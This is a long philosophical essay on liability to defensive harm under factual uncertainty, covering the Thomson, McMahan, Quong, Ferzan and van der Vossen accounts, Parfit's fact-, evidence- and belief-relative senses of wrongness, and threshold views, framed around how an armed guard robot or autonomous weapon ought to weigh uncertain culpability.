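# How an AI That Cannot Avoid Causing Harm Should Weigh Uncertain Culpability

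## What it means to be liable to harm, and three ways to judge an act done in ignorance

Defensive harm is harm that someone inflicts to stop an attack on themselves or someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Defense* (2021) notes that nearly everyone except strict pacifists accepts that it can be permissible, but philosophers disagree about what makes it so. They have mostly debated cases in which the reader knows from the start who is attacking whom. Armed guard robots will often lack this information, as will autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action once activated. Whoever designs such a machine has to decide in advance what it does when its sensors cannot distinguish attacker from victim.

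Suppose a guard machine patrols a warehouse at night. Its cameras pick up two people, Doyle and Marsh, struggling on the floor, each with a knife. Doyle is on top and about to stab Marsh. Doyle will die if the machine shoots, and Marsh will die if it doesn't, because nothing milder would work in time. The footage does not show how the fight began, so Doyle may be a robber about to kill the night watchman, or she may be the watchman, who has just overpowered a robber. The machine is an *intervener*, a third party who uses force to protect someone else. Doyle is an *apparent aggressor*, a person who appears from the evidence to be an attacker but may not be one.

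### Liability and the lesser evil

In the easy version, Doyle is the robber. She ordinarily has a right not to be killed, but she has temporarily lost it through her own conduct, so shooting her to save Marsh would not wrong her. Philosophers say that she is *liable* to the harm. (Some hold that she never had a right covering these circumstances, but the practical result is the same.) The word comes from the law, but here it does not refer to paying damages.

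McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, separates liability from desert. If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill them even when nobody needs to die. Liability gives no such reason, so if Doyle drops the knife and runs, there is no longer a case for shooting her. People are also liable only to a certain amount of harm. Someone who is about to slap you is perhaps liable to be shoved, but certainly not to be shot.

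*Culpable* means blameworthy for what one does, which is different from being liable. If somebody had slipped Doyle a drug that made her temporarily insane, she would not be culpable for attacking Marsh. Whether she would still be liable is one of the main disputes in the field.

A *lesser-evil justification* permits harming someone who still has the right not to be harmed, because doing so prevents a much greater harm. In the standard example, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless an engineer diverts it onto a track where it will kill one workman. Because the workman has done nothing to lose his right, the harm prevented has to be much greater than the harm done. For the same reason, many people think he (or his family) has a claim to compensation, and some think he may fight back.

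In the warehouse, one life is at stake on each side, so the lesser-evil justification can't support the shot. Only Doyle's liability could permit it, so the machine would have to establish which of the two is the robber. If Doyle instead had her hand on a switch that would blow up forty people next door, a designer could defend the shot without judging her guilt, because it might be permissible even if she had no idea what the switch did. The machine would then need to establish whether the bomb is real and whether shooting her would stop it. The choice of justification therefore determines which facts the machine has to establish, as well as what anyone owes Doyle's family afterwards.

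Liability also affects how much the number of people harmed matters. According to Ferzan's *Culpable Aggression* (2012), once attackers have forfeited the right not to be harmed, the defender may kill as many culpable attackers as necessary, third parties may help only the defender, and nobody owes the attackers compensation. A machine that could save one watchman only by shooting three robbers might therefore be permitted to shoot them, but it plainly would not be permitted to shoot three bystanders to save him.

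It is also possible that neither party to a fight is liable. McMahan describes a bomber pilot whose attack on a military target is proportionate but will kill innocent civilians as a side effect. In his view, the pilot keeps the right not to be killed because he acts with justification, and the civilians keep theirs. Each side may therefore defend itself against the other, but a disinterested third party must not intervene. A guard machine that treats every fight as having a right side and a wrong side rules out such cases.

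Some philosophers add a further justification, that people may give extra weight to their own lives or the lives of those close to them. That might excuse Marsh from thinking carefully about Doyle's rights, but it is hard to see how it could apply to a machine with no ties to either of them.

### Four proposed grounds of liability

What does a person have to do to become liable? Four answers dominate the literature.

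Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, argues that a person lacks the right not to be killed if she will otherwise violate yours. She can lack this right without being at fault or even acting. Thomson's examples include a driver whom a villain has drugged into trying to run you down, and a man who will land on you and crush you because a villain has pushed him off a cliff.

McMahan bases liability on moral responsibility for an unjust threat, meaning a threat to someone who is not liable to the harm and has not consented to it. A person can be liable without being to blame. If a careful driver's well-kept car goes out of control, the driver is liable to be harmed in defense of the pedestrian in its path, because he chose to set a dangerous object in motion and knew there was a small risk. The man falling from the cliff made no such choice, so he is not liable.

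In his 2020 book, Jonathan Quong argues that liability depends on whether you treat others as if they lacked rights against the harm you might impose (quoted in Bowen and Goodrich, *In Defense of No One*, 2025). The careful driver does not treat pedestrians this way, since on Quong's view they have no right that other people refrain from prudent driving. Someone who shoots an innocent man, honestly believing him to be a killer, does treat him this way and is liable.

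Ferzan requires culpable aggression for liability. The attacker must intend to kill, or be reckless about killing, without justification or excuse. A person can also be liable if she inexcusably acts in a way she knows may make the defender believe such an attack is under way, for example by brandishing an unloaded gun.

All four agree that a robber who means to kill the watchman is liable. Suppose instead that Doyle is a second watchman who has reasonably mistaken Marsh, a colleague out of uniform, for a robber. She is then a *mistaken defender*, someone who uses force on good evidence of an attack that is not happening. Thomson, McMahan and Quong would count her as liable, and Ferzan would not. If Doyle is drugged out of her mind, only Thomson would. A designer would therefore need quite different information from the sensors depending on the account. Under Thomson's, the machine needs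 only to establish that Doyle is about to kill someone who has a right not to be killed. Under Ferzan's, it would also need evidence of what Doyle intends and whether she has an excuse, which a camera is poorly suited to provide.

All four accounts face objections. Critics of Thomson, including McMahan, reply that a falling man cannot violate a right any more than a falling boulder can. Ferzan's account forbids killing the careful driver, which many people find too strict. McMahan's account makes a life depend on a difference between driver and pedestrian that he calls comparatively slight. Christie argues in *Mortal Mistakes* that Quong has no good reason for dismissing culpability.

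A designer might well be unsure which account is true, but this is doubt about morality, not about the facts. A blood test could show whether Doyle is drugged, but no evidence of that kind would settle whether a drugged attacker is liable. Van der Vossen (2016), in *Uncertain Rights Against Defense*, sets moral doubt aside to study factual doubt, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* also treats moral doubt as a separate problem. The warehouse case is a factual problem, because the machine has no way of telling who the robber is, whichever of the four accounts is true.

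### Fact, evidence and belief

Rivera-López and Venezia (2024), in *Against the Evidence-Relative View of Liability to Defensive Harm*, point out that all four accounts make liability depend on the actual facts. Even Ferzan's does, though it pays close attention to states of mind. As McMahan observed in a reply to her earlier work, the attacker must actually be culpable, and a defender's reasonable but mistaken belief is not enough. The accounts cover what would make Doyle liable, but not how to judge someone who shoots her without knowing whether she is.

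The usual tool for judging an act done in ignorance is a set of distinctions from Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011), quoted in *Not Knowing Everything That Matters* (The Philosophers' Magazine). Parfit starts from the ordinary sense of "wrong", which we use when we know all the relevant facts, and defines three other senses from it.

- An act is wrong in the *fact-relative* sense if it would be wrong in the ordinary sense were we to know all the morally relevant facts.
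- It is wrong in the *evidence-relative* sense if it would be wrong were the things that the available evidence gives us decisive reason to believe true.
- It is wrong in the *belief-relative* sense if it would be wrong were our actual beliefs about the facts true, whether or not the evidence supports them.

An example from Frank Jackson, discussed in the encyclopedia's entry on uncertainty, shows why the facts alone are not enough to judge an act. Jill, a doctor, has a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it without curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. Suppose a cure has a value of 100, relief 90 and death −100. Drugs B and C then each have an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−100) = 0, while A is certain to yield 90, so Jill ought to prescribe A. Yet A is the one drug she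 knows to be wrong in the fact-relative sense, because a doctor who knew everything would prescribe the cure.

The same thing can happen in the warehouse if the machine has a shock weapon that would drop both fighters and burn them both. Using it would certainly injure someone who may be entirely innocent, and a machine with full information would disable only the robber. But with the information it has, the machine very probably ought to shock both. It would never do so if it followed the rule "do whatever is most likely to be right in fact".

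In the original case, with only the gun, the evidence may point to Doyle as the attacker or away from her, and she may or may not be the attacker. The table gives the verdict on shooting her in each of the four combinations. It assumes that she is liable to be killed if she is the attacker, that the evidence is strong either way, and that the agent believes what it supports.

| | Doyle is the attacker | Doyle is not the attacker |
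|---|---|---|
| **Evidence shows her as the attacker** | Fact-relative: permitted<br>Evidence-relative: permitted<br>Belief-relative: permitted | *False positive*<br>Fact-relative: wrong<br>Evidence-relative: permitted<br>Belief-relative: permitted |
| **Evidence shows her as no attacker** | *False negative*<br>Fact-relative: permitted<br>Evidence-relative: wrong<br>Belief-relative: wrong | Fact-relative: wrong<br>Evidence-relative: wrong<br>Belief-relative: wrong |

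The belief-relative and evidence-relative verdicts differ when belief doesn't match the evidence. A machine may not have beliefs, but the label its software acts on can stand in for one. If the video plainly shows Doyle in a watchman's uniform but a bug labels her "intruder", shooting her is permitted in the belief-relative sense but wrong in the evidence-relative sense. The belief-relative standard is close to useless for a designer because it would permit anything a broken classifier did.

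The table also simplifies the evidence. Parfit's definition covers misleading evidence, but if a sensor puts the chance that Doyle is the attacker at 60 per cent, nobody has decisive reason to believe either that she is or that she isn't. Someone still has to decide how high the probability must be to act on it.

A *false positive* means classing a person who is no threat as a threat, and a *false negative* means classing a real attacker as harmless. In a fight between two people, these errors tend to occur together, though engineers usually treat them as separate quantities to trade off against each other. If the machine wrongly classes Doyle as the attacker, it has normally also classed the real attacker, Marsh, as the victim, so by firing it kills an innocent person and rescues the one who was trying to kill her. The exception is a fight in which each person has mistaken the other for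 a robber. A person who is no threat can still lose their rights against defensive force. On Ferzan's account, such force would not wrong someone who waves an unloaded gun to frighten another person, even though classing them as a threat is a false positive.

In the false-negative cell, shooting Doyle is permitted in one sense even though all the machine's evidence counts against it. Thomson accepts this sort of result, odd as it looks at first. She imagines Alfred, who wants his dying wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison. Unknown to him, it is the only cure for her illness. Thomson says he may give it to her, though he is gravely at fault for doing so with that intention. Van der Vossen describes how a fact-relative theorist would judge a man who shoots a real killer when the evidence indicates that the killer is only an actor. The theorist would say the shooter was terribly irresponsible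 and is culpable, but violated nobody's rights.

People disagree mainly about the false-positive cell. Suppose the evidence against Doyle was excellent but she was in fact the watchman. On a fact-relative view, shooting her violated her rights. A human guard who shot her could claim at most an excuse, which in Thomson's usage means that the guard acted wrongly but is less at fault, or not at fault at all. A machine may not be capable of being at fault for anything, so if a machine shot her, the question of excuse would seem to pass to the people who built and deployed it. Van der Vossen rejects the fact-relative verdict and argues that good evidence of an attack can itself make a person like Doyle liable. Rivera-López and Venezia answer that her liability should still depend on the facts, even if in some contexts the evidence determines what a guard may do.

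## The stranded motorist mistaken for a murderer: does liability follow the facts or the evidence?

Van der Vossen and his critics argue mostly about a case that McMahan introduced. In van der Vossen's version, which he calls Mistaken Attacker, Vince's car breaks down and he knocks on Annie's door for help. The police have warned Annie about a murderer who has escaped from a nearby prison, and Vince fits their description perfectly because he is the murderer's twin. Annie concludes that he is about to attack her, so she attacks him first. The misleading evidence isn't her fault or Vince's, since in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version he doesn't know that his brother has escaped and only wants to use the phone.

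Suppose Annie has a shotgun, and shooting Vince would be the only way to stop him if he were a murderer. Does she wrong him if she shoots? If he is armed, may he shoot her first? If he survives, does she owe him anything? Annie is not to blame. The dispute is about whether she blamelessly violates his right not to be shot, or whether he has no such right against her while her evidence points to him. Van der Vossen holds that Vince has no such right, though he admits that he once thought this view clearly wrong.

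### The argument from the bomb

What changed his mind was a second case, Uncertain Rescue, which he models on Jackson's example of the doctor and the three drugs. Annie now has evidence that Vince is about to set off a bomb that will kill at least a hundred innocent people. There are three ways to stop him:

- Option A kills only Vince.
- Option B kills Vince and five of the innocent people.
- Option C kills Vince and ninety-five of them.

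Annie knows how to carry out B. She knows the other two methods are A and C, but not which is which, and she has no time to find out. If she tries for A, she has an even chance of getting C. That gamble would kill 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 95 = 47.5 innocent people on average, while B kills five for certain.

Van der Vossen says that Annie ought to take B, and it is hard to disagree. Yet if the facts alone determined what she ought to do, she ought to take A, since B kills five innocent people she could have saved. He doesn't think we can say that A is the right choice but that Annie has an excuse for taking B, because someone deciding what to do wants to know what would be justified, and an excuse for doing the wrong thing doesn't tell her that. Gambling and happening to get A wouldn't justify her choice either, because she would still have put ninety-five lives in needless danger. The five people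 who die under B have reason to regret her choice, but he doubts that they could have demanded a different one. The people whom B would certainly have saved could demand that she not gamble with their lives.

So Annie ought to do what van der Vossen, borrowing a term from the philosopher Michael Zimmerman, calls her best bet in light of the evidence. (He denies that this is always the option with the highest expected value, using an example of a crowd in which ninety people out of a hundred are attackers.) He then takes this conclusion back to the doorstep:

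1. What Annie ought to do depends on her best bet, not on facts she has no way of knowing.
2. Given the police warning, her best bet leaves her free to attack Vince. It is therefore false that she ought not to attack him.
3. If it is false that she ought not to attack him, then, other things equal, she doesn't wrong him by attacking.
4. If she doesn't wrong him, she breaches no duty that she owes him.
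5. If she breaches no duty that she owes him, she violates no right of his, because a right against someone is the other side of that person's duty.
6. Vince therefore has no right against the attack, which is what it means to be liable to it.

On his theory, Vince is liable only if Annie justifiably believes either that Vince is about to do something that would in fact violate someone's rights, or that he has culpably done something that would violate them if it succeeded. The second kind of belief covers a hitman whose gun jams. If Annie had instead taken Vince for a murderer because of a cognitive bias, her belief would be unjustified and she would violate his rights by shooting him, even if the bias excused her.

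### Does permission to attack remove the right?

One could resist the argument at step 2. In Uncertain Rescue, Annie knows that B is not in fact the best option. On the doorstep, she has no reason to think that the facts and her evidence differ, so she never has to choose which to follow. Still, it would be odd if what she ought to do depended on her evidence in one case and on the facts in the other. If we grant that she may attack, the argument depends on step 3, which infers "Annie doesn't wrong Vince by doing it" from "Annie may do it".

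Uncertain Rescue is itself a reason to doubt that move. Annie ought to take B, but the five bystanders she kills have lost no rights, and van der Vossen himself calls them non-liable. She may kill them because she saves so many others, which is a lesser-evil justification. So a person can do what she ought to do and still kill people who have a right not to be killed.

The words "other things equal" are supposed to deal with this. In Uncertain Rescue other things are not equal, because ninety-five lives outweigh the rights of the five. On the doorstep there is one life on each side, so nothing outweighs any right that Vince has. Van der Vossen can say that if Annie may shoot him anyway, it must be because he has no right that needs to be outweighed.

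But Annie could instead be permitted to shoot because she has excellent evidence that Vince has lost his right, whether or not he has. Parfit's distinctions let us say this without separating rights from duties. In the fact-relative sense, Vince has a right and Annie has a duty not to shoot him, which she breaches without fault. In the evidence-relative sense, neither the right nor the duty exists. Steps 1 and 2 concern only the evidence-relative sense, so they don't show that Vince lacks the right in the fact-relative sense.

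Van der Vossen would reply that a duty is useless if no conscientious person in Annie's position could recognize it, and that a right is not worth having if it makes no practical difference. He wants a single sense of "ought", the one we use when we ask what to do. This is a serious reply, but Vince's fact-relative right may make a practical difference. It could explain why he has a claim to an apology, or why Annie should pay his hospital bill. It also fits how people learn about their mistakes. Suppose a neighbor shouts to Annie that the man at the door is the murderer's brother. On van der Vossen's theory, Vince regains his right against her when she hears this. It seems more natural to say that she has found out about a right he had all along.

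Rivera-López and Venezia also distinguish liability from permission. They note that a right can protect someone even if others are permitted to infringe it in particular cases, depending on how stringent the right is.

Helen Frowe had already proposed a split of this kind. *The Justified Infliction of Unjust Harm* (Frowe 2009) separates the justness of inflicting a harm from the justness of the harm itself. In a 2010 paper, she develops the idea by arguing that defenders may kill if they reasonably believe that they are innocent and that the other person will otherwise kill them, but that whether that person is liable depends on the facts. Her example is an actor who, while rehearsing a gangster play, points a replica gun at a passer-by and says he is going to kill him. The passer-by may shoot, but the actor isn't liable. Frowe ties permission to evidence because a rule can't guide people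 if it requires them to act differently in situations they can't tell apart. She doesn't do the same for liability because our protection against harm would then depend on what other people happen to know.

Van der Vossen doesn't think the split gains anything. If defenders can't know the facts that would determine what they may do, they can't know the facts that determine liability either. The split also doesn't make Vince safer, since Annie may shoot him on both theories, and being shot is presumably what worries him. More importantly, van der Vossen thinks the split is incoherent. If Vince isn't liable, he has a right not to be shot, so Annie has a duty not to shoot him and, other things equal, may not do so.

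The charge of incoherence relies on the same move as step 3, so it is no stronger than the original argument. The reply to the complaint that liability would be useless is that people often learn later what they couldn't know at the time. By the next morning the police may have caught the real murderer, and what Annie owes Vince can depend on that. But Frowe needs to explain why Annie may kill someone who still has his right not to be killed, when doing so saves at most one life.

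In *Helen Frowe’s “Practical Account of Self-Defence”*, Uwe Steinhoff (2013) sees no need for evidence-relative permission. He points out that a recipe calling for a pound of flour guides a cook perfectly well, even though the bag may contain a powder that only looks like flour. Likewise, Annie would do the same thing whether the rule permitted her to shoot "an unjust attacker" or "what appears to be an unjust attacker". He adds that the law in Germany, Denmark, Sweden and Liechtenstein does not treat force against a merely apparent attacker as justified self-defense. Such an account can still excuse the person who used force.

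Steinhoff's reply works for Mistaken Attacker, but not for Uncertain Rescue. If a rule required Annie to take the option that kills only Vince, she could follow it only by risking ninety-five lives. The reply therefore shows only that we could judge Mistaken Attacker by the facts, not every choice made in ignorance.

### Whose evidence counts?

So far the evidence has been Annie's evidence about Vince. Rivera-López and Venezia define the evidence-relative view of liability roughly as the view that people are liable if and only if they act in a way that gives a supposed victim sufficient evidence that they pose a threat of unjust harm, whether or not they really do. But philosophers also use the name for a quite different view, on which liability depends on the evidence that the person posing the threat has.

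Strawser (2023), in *The Evidence-Relative View of Liability Attribution*, defends the view that people who pose an unjust threat are liable only if they violate the norms that apply to them given their own evidence. On this view, Vince is not liable, because knocking on a door to ask for help was not wrong by his own evidence or by any other standard. Annie would not be liable either, because shooting him is consistent with the norms that apply to her, given what the police told her. On van der Vossen's view, both are liable. Vince is liable to Annie because of her evidence, and Annie is liable to Vince because he knows he is harmless and can see that she is about to violate his rights.

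In a case from Quong, a group of soldiers has convincing but false evidence that a neighboring group is about to attack, so they set out to attack first. If only the soldiers' own evidence mattered, they would not be liable, and it would be hard to explain why their innocent neighbors may shoot them. Van der Vossen can explain it because, on his theory, the neighbors' evidence determines whether the soldiers are liable to them. The neighbors know they weren't planning an attack, so they have good evidence that the soldiers are about to violate their rights.

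People who hide what they are doing are a problem for van der Vossen's theory. Suppose a group is killing innocent people and threatens the families of anyone who might report it, so that nobody outside has any evidence. On his theory, the killers would not be liable to anyone outside. Van der Vossen accepts this and says that people can sometimes acquire rights by doing wrong. His example is Chuck, who murders Beth and so inherits her money under her will. The comparison doesn't help him much, because many legal systems prevent murderers from inheriting from their victims so that they don't gain from the crime.

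Quong's own account uses both facts and evidence. Someone who is responsible for a threat to innocent people is liable if, on her evidence, the act would be permissible only on the assumption that the people it may harm are liable. He adds a clause for people who rely on false moral beliefs. Given her evidence, Annie could justify shooting only by assuming that Vince is liable, and in fact he is not. She is therefore liable to him.

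Van der Vossen objects that this is unfair to Annie. She took her best bet, and in his view she contributed no more to the situation than Vince did, since Vince chose to knock on her door even though he has a murderous twin. But it is strange to hold that against Vince, who doesn't know that his twin has escaped. Rivera-López and Venezia consider a similar case, in which a customer reaches for his phone and a defender thinks he is trying to kill her. They think it matters whether the customer knows how she will take the gesture, and whether he merely ignores this or means to scare her. These considerations favor Vince, because he had no idea how his knock would look.

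The fairness objection may also not apply to Quong's account. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quong bases liability on the failure to respect a right that someone actually has, not on who should fairly bear a cost. The encyclopedia also reports objections from David Clark that seem harder to answer. A demolition worker who wrongly believes that a building is empty makes no assumption about anyone's rights, because he doesn't think anyone is there. Clark thinks such mistakes can make someone liable, but on Quong's account they can't.

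Burri (2025), in *Respect for Rights and Liability to Defensive Harm*, argues that rights protect people against harm as it really is, but that the duties they impose on others depend on what those others are in a position to know. People become liable by disrespecting rights. If Annie does everything that Vince's right requires of someone with her evidence, she respects the right even though she shoots him, so she would not be liable. Once someone has disrespected a right, the amount of harm they are liable to depends on what a defender reasonably takes to be necessary and proportionate.

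The table applies the main accounts to Mistaken Attacker. McMahan and Ferzan are included for comparison.

| Account | What liability depends on | Is Vince liable to Annie? | Is Annie liable to Vince? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McMahan | Responsibility for a threat that is unjust in fact | No | Yes |
| Quong | Acting on the assumption that people lack rights that they in fact have | No | Yes |
| Ferzan | Actual culpability | No | No |
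| Strawser | Violating the norms that apply given one's own evidence | No | No |
| Burri | Disrespecting a right, given what one can know | No | No |
| Van der Vossen | The defender's evidence about the other person | Yes | Yes |

Only van der Vossen's account makes Vince liable. Under the other evidence-based accounts in the table, Annie doesn't lose her rights through an honest mistake, and Vince keeps his too.

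### Sharing out harm or enforcing rights

Some philosophers find it obvious that Annie should bear the consequences of her mistake, while others find this obviously unfair. Petersen (2026), in *Collective Responsibility and Liability to Harm in War*, traces the disagreement to two ideas of what a theory of self-defense is supposed to do.

Montague, McMahan and Otsuka treat self-defense as a question of *distributive justice*, about who should fairly bear an unavoidable harm. Philosophers in this tradition usually distinguish option luck, which is the result of a gamble someone chose to take, from brute luck, which is what happens to someone regardless of any such choice. Buying shares that then fall in value is bad option luck, while being born with an illness is bad brute luck. Other things equal, it is fairer for people to bear the results of their own option luck than for others to bear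 them.

Petersen argues that this framework needs the fact-relative view. When Annie decides to shoot, she takes a moral gamble that the facts match her evidence. They don't, so if someone has to die, it should be Annie. On the evidence-relative view, Annie would count as a victim of brute luck, just like Vince. The framework would then give no basis for choosing between them, even though its purpose is to determine who should bear the harm.

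How convincing this is depends on whether Annie really gambled. An investor can leave the money in the bank, but Annie has no safe option as far as she knows, because if she does nothing the murderer may kill her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the twin is a notorious child-killer and the homeowner has a child in the house. Parents are plausibly required to defend their children, so the homeowner would lose her rights by doing what her evidence tells her she must do. That hardly resembles a gamble that she could have declined. (Quong disagrees, and holds that even a person in this position can be liable.)

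A more general problem with treating liability as a matter of fair shares is that it seems to depend on the confrontation, not on how much good fortune each person has had. Suppose Vince has had every advantage and Annie has had nothing but misfortune. A fair distribution of burdens over their whole lives might favor saving Annie, but it would be very odd to conclude that this gives her a stronger claim to shoot him.

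Quong and Burri instead treat self-defense as the *enforcement of rights*. Annie has a right that others not harm her, and anyone who threatens to violate it forfeits a right of their own, which allows her to enforce hers. Such a theory has to specify what people may do to protect their rights, but it doesn't have to distribute every unavoidable harm fairly, and it can leave some conflicts without a single just outcome. Petersen holds that this framework is compatible with either a fact-relative or an evidence-relative view, since Thomson combines it with a fact-relative account. But some of its supporters also want people to have control over whether they lose their rights, and Petersen argues that only the evidence-relative view gives them this control, because nobody then loses a right through facts they couldn't have known.

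Control is a good reason to protect Annie, but it gives little support to van der Vossen's conclusion about Vince, who would lose his right because of his brother's escape and a police warning he has never heard. He would not know he had lost it and could not easily find out. If a supposed attacker's rights depend on the defender's evidence, he has less control over them than he would on the fact-relative view. Someone who values control should therefore look to the evidence of the person whose rights are at stake, as Strawser does.

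Petersen also argues that the evidence-relative view becomes implausible when the defender relies on a lesser-evil justification. Suppose an engineer has convincing evidence that a runaway trolley will kill five people, so she diverts it toward a workman, but the main track is in fact empty. If her evidence were enough to preserve all her rights, she and the workman would be equally permitted to defend themselves against each other, even though killing him would save no one.

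Petersen distinguishes the engineer from Annie by whether there is a moral reason to let people keep their rights when they in fact wrong someone. Annie has good evidence that, unless she acts, she will bear an unreasonable burden or fail in a duty to protect someone, and that she can prevent this without wrongful harm. It would be hard on her to lose her rights for acting on that evidence. Frowe's split also needs an explanation of how Annie may harm someone who keeps his right when no greater good is at stake, and this could provide it. The engineer generally has no such reason on her side, because she usually isn't protecting herself or fulfilling a duty, and she already knows that the workman has a right not to be killed.

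Petersen applies this to soldiers who have good but false evidence that their war is just. They may keep their rights when they attack enemy soldiers, whom they believe are liable, but they lose them when they cause collateral damage to civilians, which usually requires a lesser-evil justification. Few armies can fight without endangering civilians, so in practice soldiers on the unjust side will rarely be the moral equals of those on the just side.

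The distinction also weakens the argument from the bomb. Van der Vossen starts with a case in which Annie kills five bystanders as the lesser evil, and uses it to draw a conclusion about one in which she thinks her target is liable. If evidence affects people's rights differently in the two kinds of case, someone can agree that Annie should take option B without being committed to a view about Vince.

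### Fighting back, getting help, and being compensated

Vince can see Annie raising the shotgun. On McMahan's and Quong's accounts, he may shoot her if he has to, because she is liable and he is not. Van der Vossen agrees that Vince may shoot, but says Annie may shoot him too, and calls this a tragedy in which each becomes liable to the other through no fault of their own.

If Annie is not liable, Vince needs some other justification. Some philosophers would let him give extra weight to his own life. Petersen suggests that on the evidence-relative view each may fight because each has good evidence that the other threatens their rights. Neither would be liable, and any harm either inflicted would be a justified infringement of the other's rights. Vallentyne (2011), in *Enforcement Rights Against Non-Culpable Non-Just Intrusion*, considers attackers who falsely but justifiably believe that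 their attack is permissible. Force used against them has to reduce the harm from such attacks, and how much is allowed depends partly on how far the attacker is responsible for the harm.

Vince's permission to fight back has limits on any plausible view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if he could save himself by stepping aside, he would seem to wrong Annie, the homeowner, by killing her, and she or her family might be entitled to compensation. These limits are stricter than they would be against a real murderer, because Annie is trying to do the right thing. If Vince has time to shout his name and explain about his brother, he should probably do that first.

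The accounts differ most over outsiders. Suppose the neighbor who knows about the twins arrives at the same moment as a police officer who has seen only the warning. On van der Vossen's theory, Annie is liable to the neighbor and Vince is liable to the officer. Each outsider may help a different person, and they could end up permissibly shooting at each other. On McMahan's account only Vince has a claim to be defended, so the officer would be making an honest mistake. If neither Annie nor Vince is liable, as Strawser's view implies, it is hard to see what would entitle the neighbor to shoot Annie, with only one life to save on each side. Yet surely someone who knows that Vince is innocent may take his side. (Whether a machine in the neighbor's position would have the same permissions as a person is a separate question.)

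Steinhoff argues that Frowe's split also makes it unclear what outsiders should do. If Annie acts permissibly, an outsider who knows that Vince isn't liable still doesn't know whether to interfere, because third parties generally shouldn't prevent others from acting permissibly. If her attack is impermissible but excusable, it is much easier to explain why the police should stop her.

Van der Vossen is somewhat reassured that better-informed outsiders may defend Vince. He argues that as long as people usually judge liability correctly, his theory will tend to protect people's actual rights in practice. But this reassurance depends on people having different evidence. If everyone in the neighborhood has received the same police warning, Vince is liable to all of them, and he has less protection the more widely the mistake has spread.

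Finally, suppose Annie shoots and Vince survives. If he was liable in the same sense as an ordinary attacker, nobody owes him compensation and he has to pay his own hospital bill. Van der Vossen doesn't draw this conclusion, but it is hard for him to avoid. He says that when a careless person looking at a phone knocks someone off a cliff, compensation is due because the accident violated the victim's rights. On his theory, Annie has violated none of Vince's rights. He could base compensation on something else, such as sympathy or a public fund, but neither would give Vince a claim against Annie for wronging him.

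On the fact-relative view, it is much easier to say that Annie owes him something. This needn't mean she should have acted differently. *Defensive and Remedial Liability* distinguishes having a duty to pay compensation from others being allowed to impose a cost on you without wronging you. A court might be entitled to make Annie pay even if she had no reason to offer the money beforehand. One may still think it harsh to make her pay the full amount when she did her best, and prefer that the state pay it, particularly if the police warning failed to mention that the murderer had a twin.

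Clark's work on mistaken defense suggests a way to separate Vince from people who bring such mistakes on themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Clark thinks that a prankster who points a realistic fake gun at a stranger and shouts "Time to die!" keeps the right not to be harmed but loses the rights that normally go with it: to complain, to fight back, to have others help and to receive compensation. Vince did nothing comparable, so there is no reason to think he loses any of these. On van der Vossen's theory, however, he and the prankster are both liable simply because someone had good evidence against them.

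## The skier who may or may not mean to kill: how sure must one be?

In Mistaken Attacker, Annie has no reason to doubt the police, so philosophers can argue about what she may do without asking how strong her evidence has to be. Most evidence is weaker than hers. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson 2006) describes a skier about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten innocent people. Only shooting the skier will save them. The skier may be trying to kill them or have no idea that anyone is in danger. The case raises the question of how likely the skier's guilt must be before someone with a rifle may shoot.

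The skier case has fewer unknowns than the warehouse case. The skier will certainly start the avalanche and shooting the skier would certainly prevent it, so the only doubt is about what the skier knows and intends. Shooting an oblivious skier would still save ten people, but a guard machine that shot the wrong fighter would save only the robber. So a level of doubt that seems tolerable in the skier case may be much too high in the warehouse case.

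Whether the doubt matters also depends on what makes people liable. On Thomson's account, even an oblivious skier is liable, so the doubt doesn't matter. On Ferzan's, the skier's liability depends on whether he means to kill. Smith and Jackson aim their case at *absolutists*, who hold that certain acts are wrong however much good they would do, and they assume that an absolutist would forbid killing an oblivious skier. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, points out that many absolutists would not. But we can take one who would, because she thinks people ought to kill a murderer to save his victims but must never kill an innocent person, even one who is about to cause ten deaths.

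### From certainty to a threshold

If she says that nobody may shoot while there is any chance that the skier is innocent, then nobody may ever shoot, because there is always some chance. The same standard would rule out nearly every other act. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on uncertainty, driving a friend to the airport carries some risk of killing a pedestrian. Lee-Stronach, in *Morality, Uncertainty*, calls this the Paralysis Problem.

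Or she might apply her prohibition only when she is certain that the skier is innocent. This would make the prohibition useless, because nobody is ever completely certain of another person's innocence. Even a 1% chance that the skier is a murderer would be enough to permit killing him to save the ten.

An intermediate option is the *threshold view*, on which harming is permitted once the probability that the target is innocent falls below a fixed level, say 5%. In Huemer's version, the good consequences must also be large enough. Above that level, no consequences are good enough. The level could differ between prohibitions, so that people may run a larger risk of breaking a promise than of killing someone.

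An obvious objection is that any particular number, such as 5% rather than 4%, is arbitrary. The threshold is supposed to mark where killing someone becomes absolutely wrong, and it is hard to believe that a million lives could justify shooting a skier with a 4.9% chance of innocence but not one with a 5.1% chance. One could reply that speed limits are arbitrary too, and that whoever programs a guard machine has to enter some number, but a speed limit is only a convention that people adopt because they need one.

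### Two skiers

Smith and Jackson's main objection is that risks add up. Suppose a second skier is heading down another path and will kill ten other people, and each skier independently has a 4% chance of being innocent. With a threshold of 5%, the rifleman may shoot either. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is 1 − 0.96 × 0.96 = 7.84%, so he apparently may not shoot both. With ten such skiers the chance rises to about 34%, and with seventeen to just over 50%.

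Huemer thinks this violates a principle he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong. If you may do A whether or not you do B, and may do B whether or not you do A, then you may do both. The words "whether or not" exclude cases like that of a bomb technician who can defuse a bomb by cutting either the red wire or the blue one, but will set it off by cutting both. She may not cut the red wire if she has already cut the blue one. The skiers are different, because shooting one doesn't affect whether the other is a murderer.

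Judging each shot separately and ignoring the total doesn't help the absolutist, because the verdict would then depend on how many bullets the rifleman uses, and surely that can't matter morally. The threshold would let him kill the two skiers with two shots. But if he could kill both with one bullet, that single act would have a 7.84% chance of killing someone innocent, so the threshold would forbid it.

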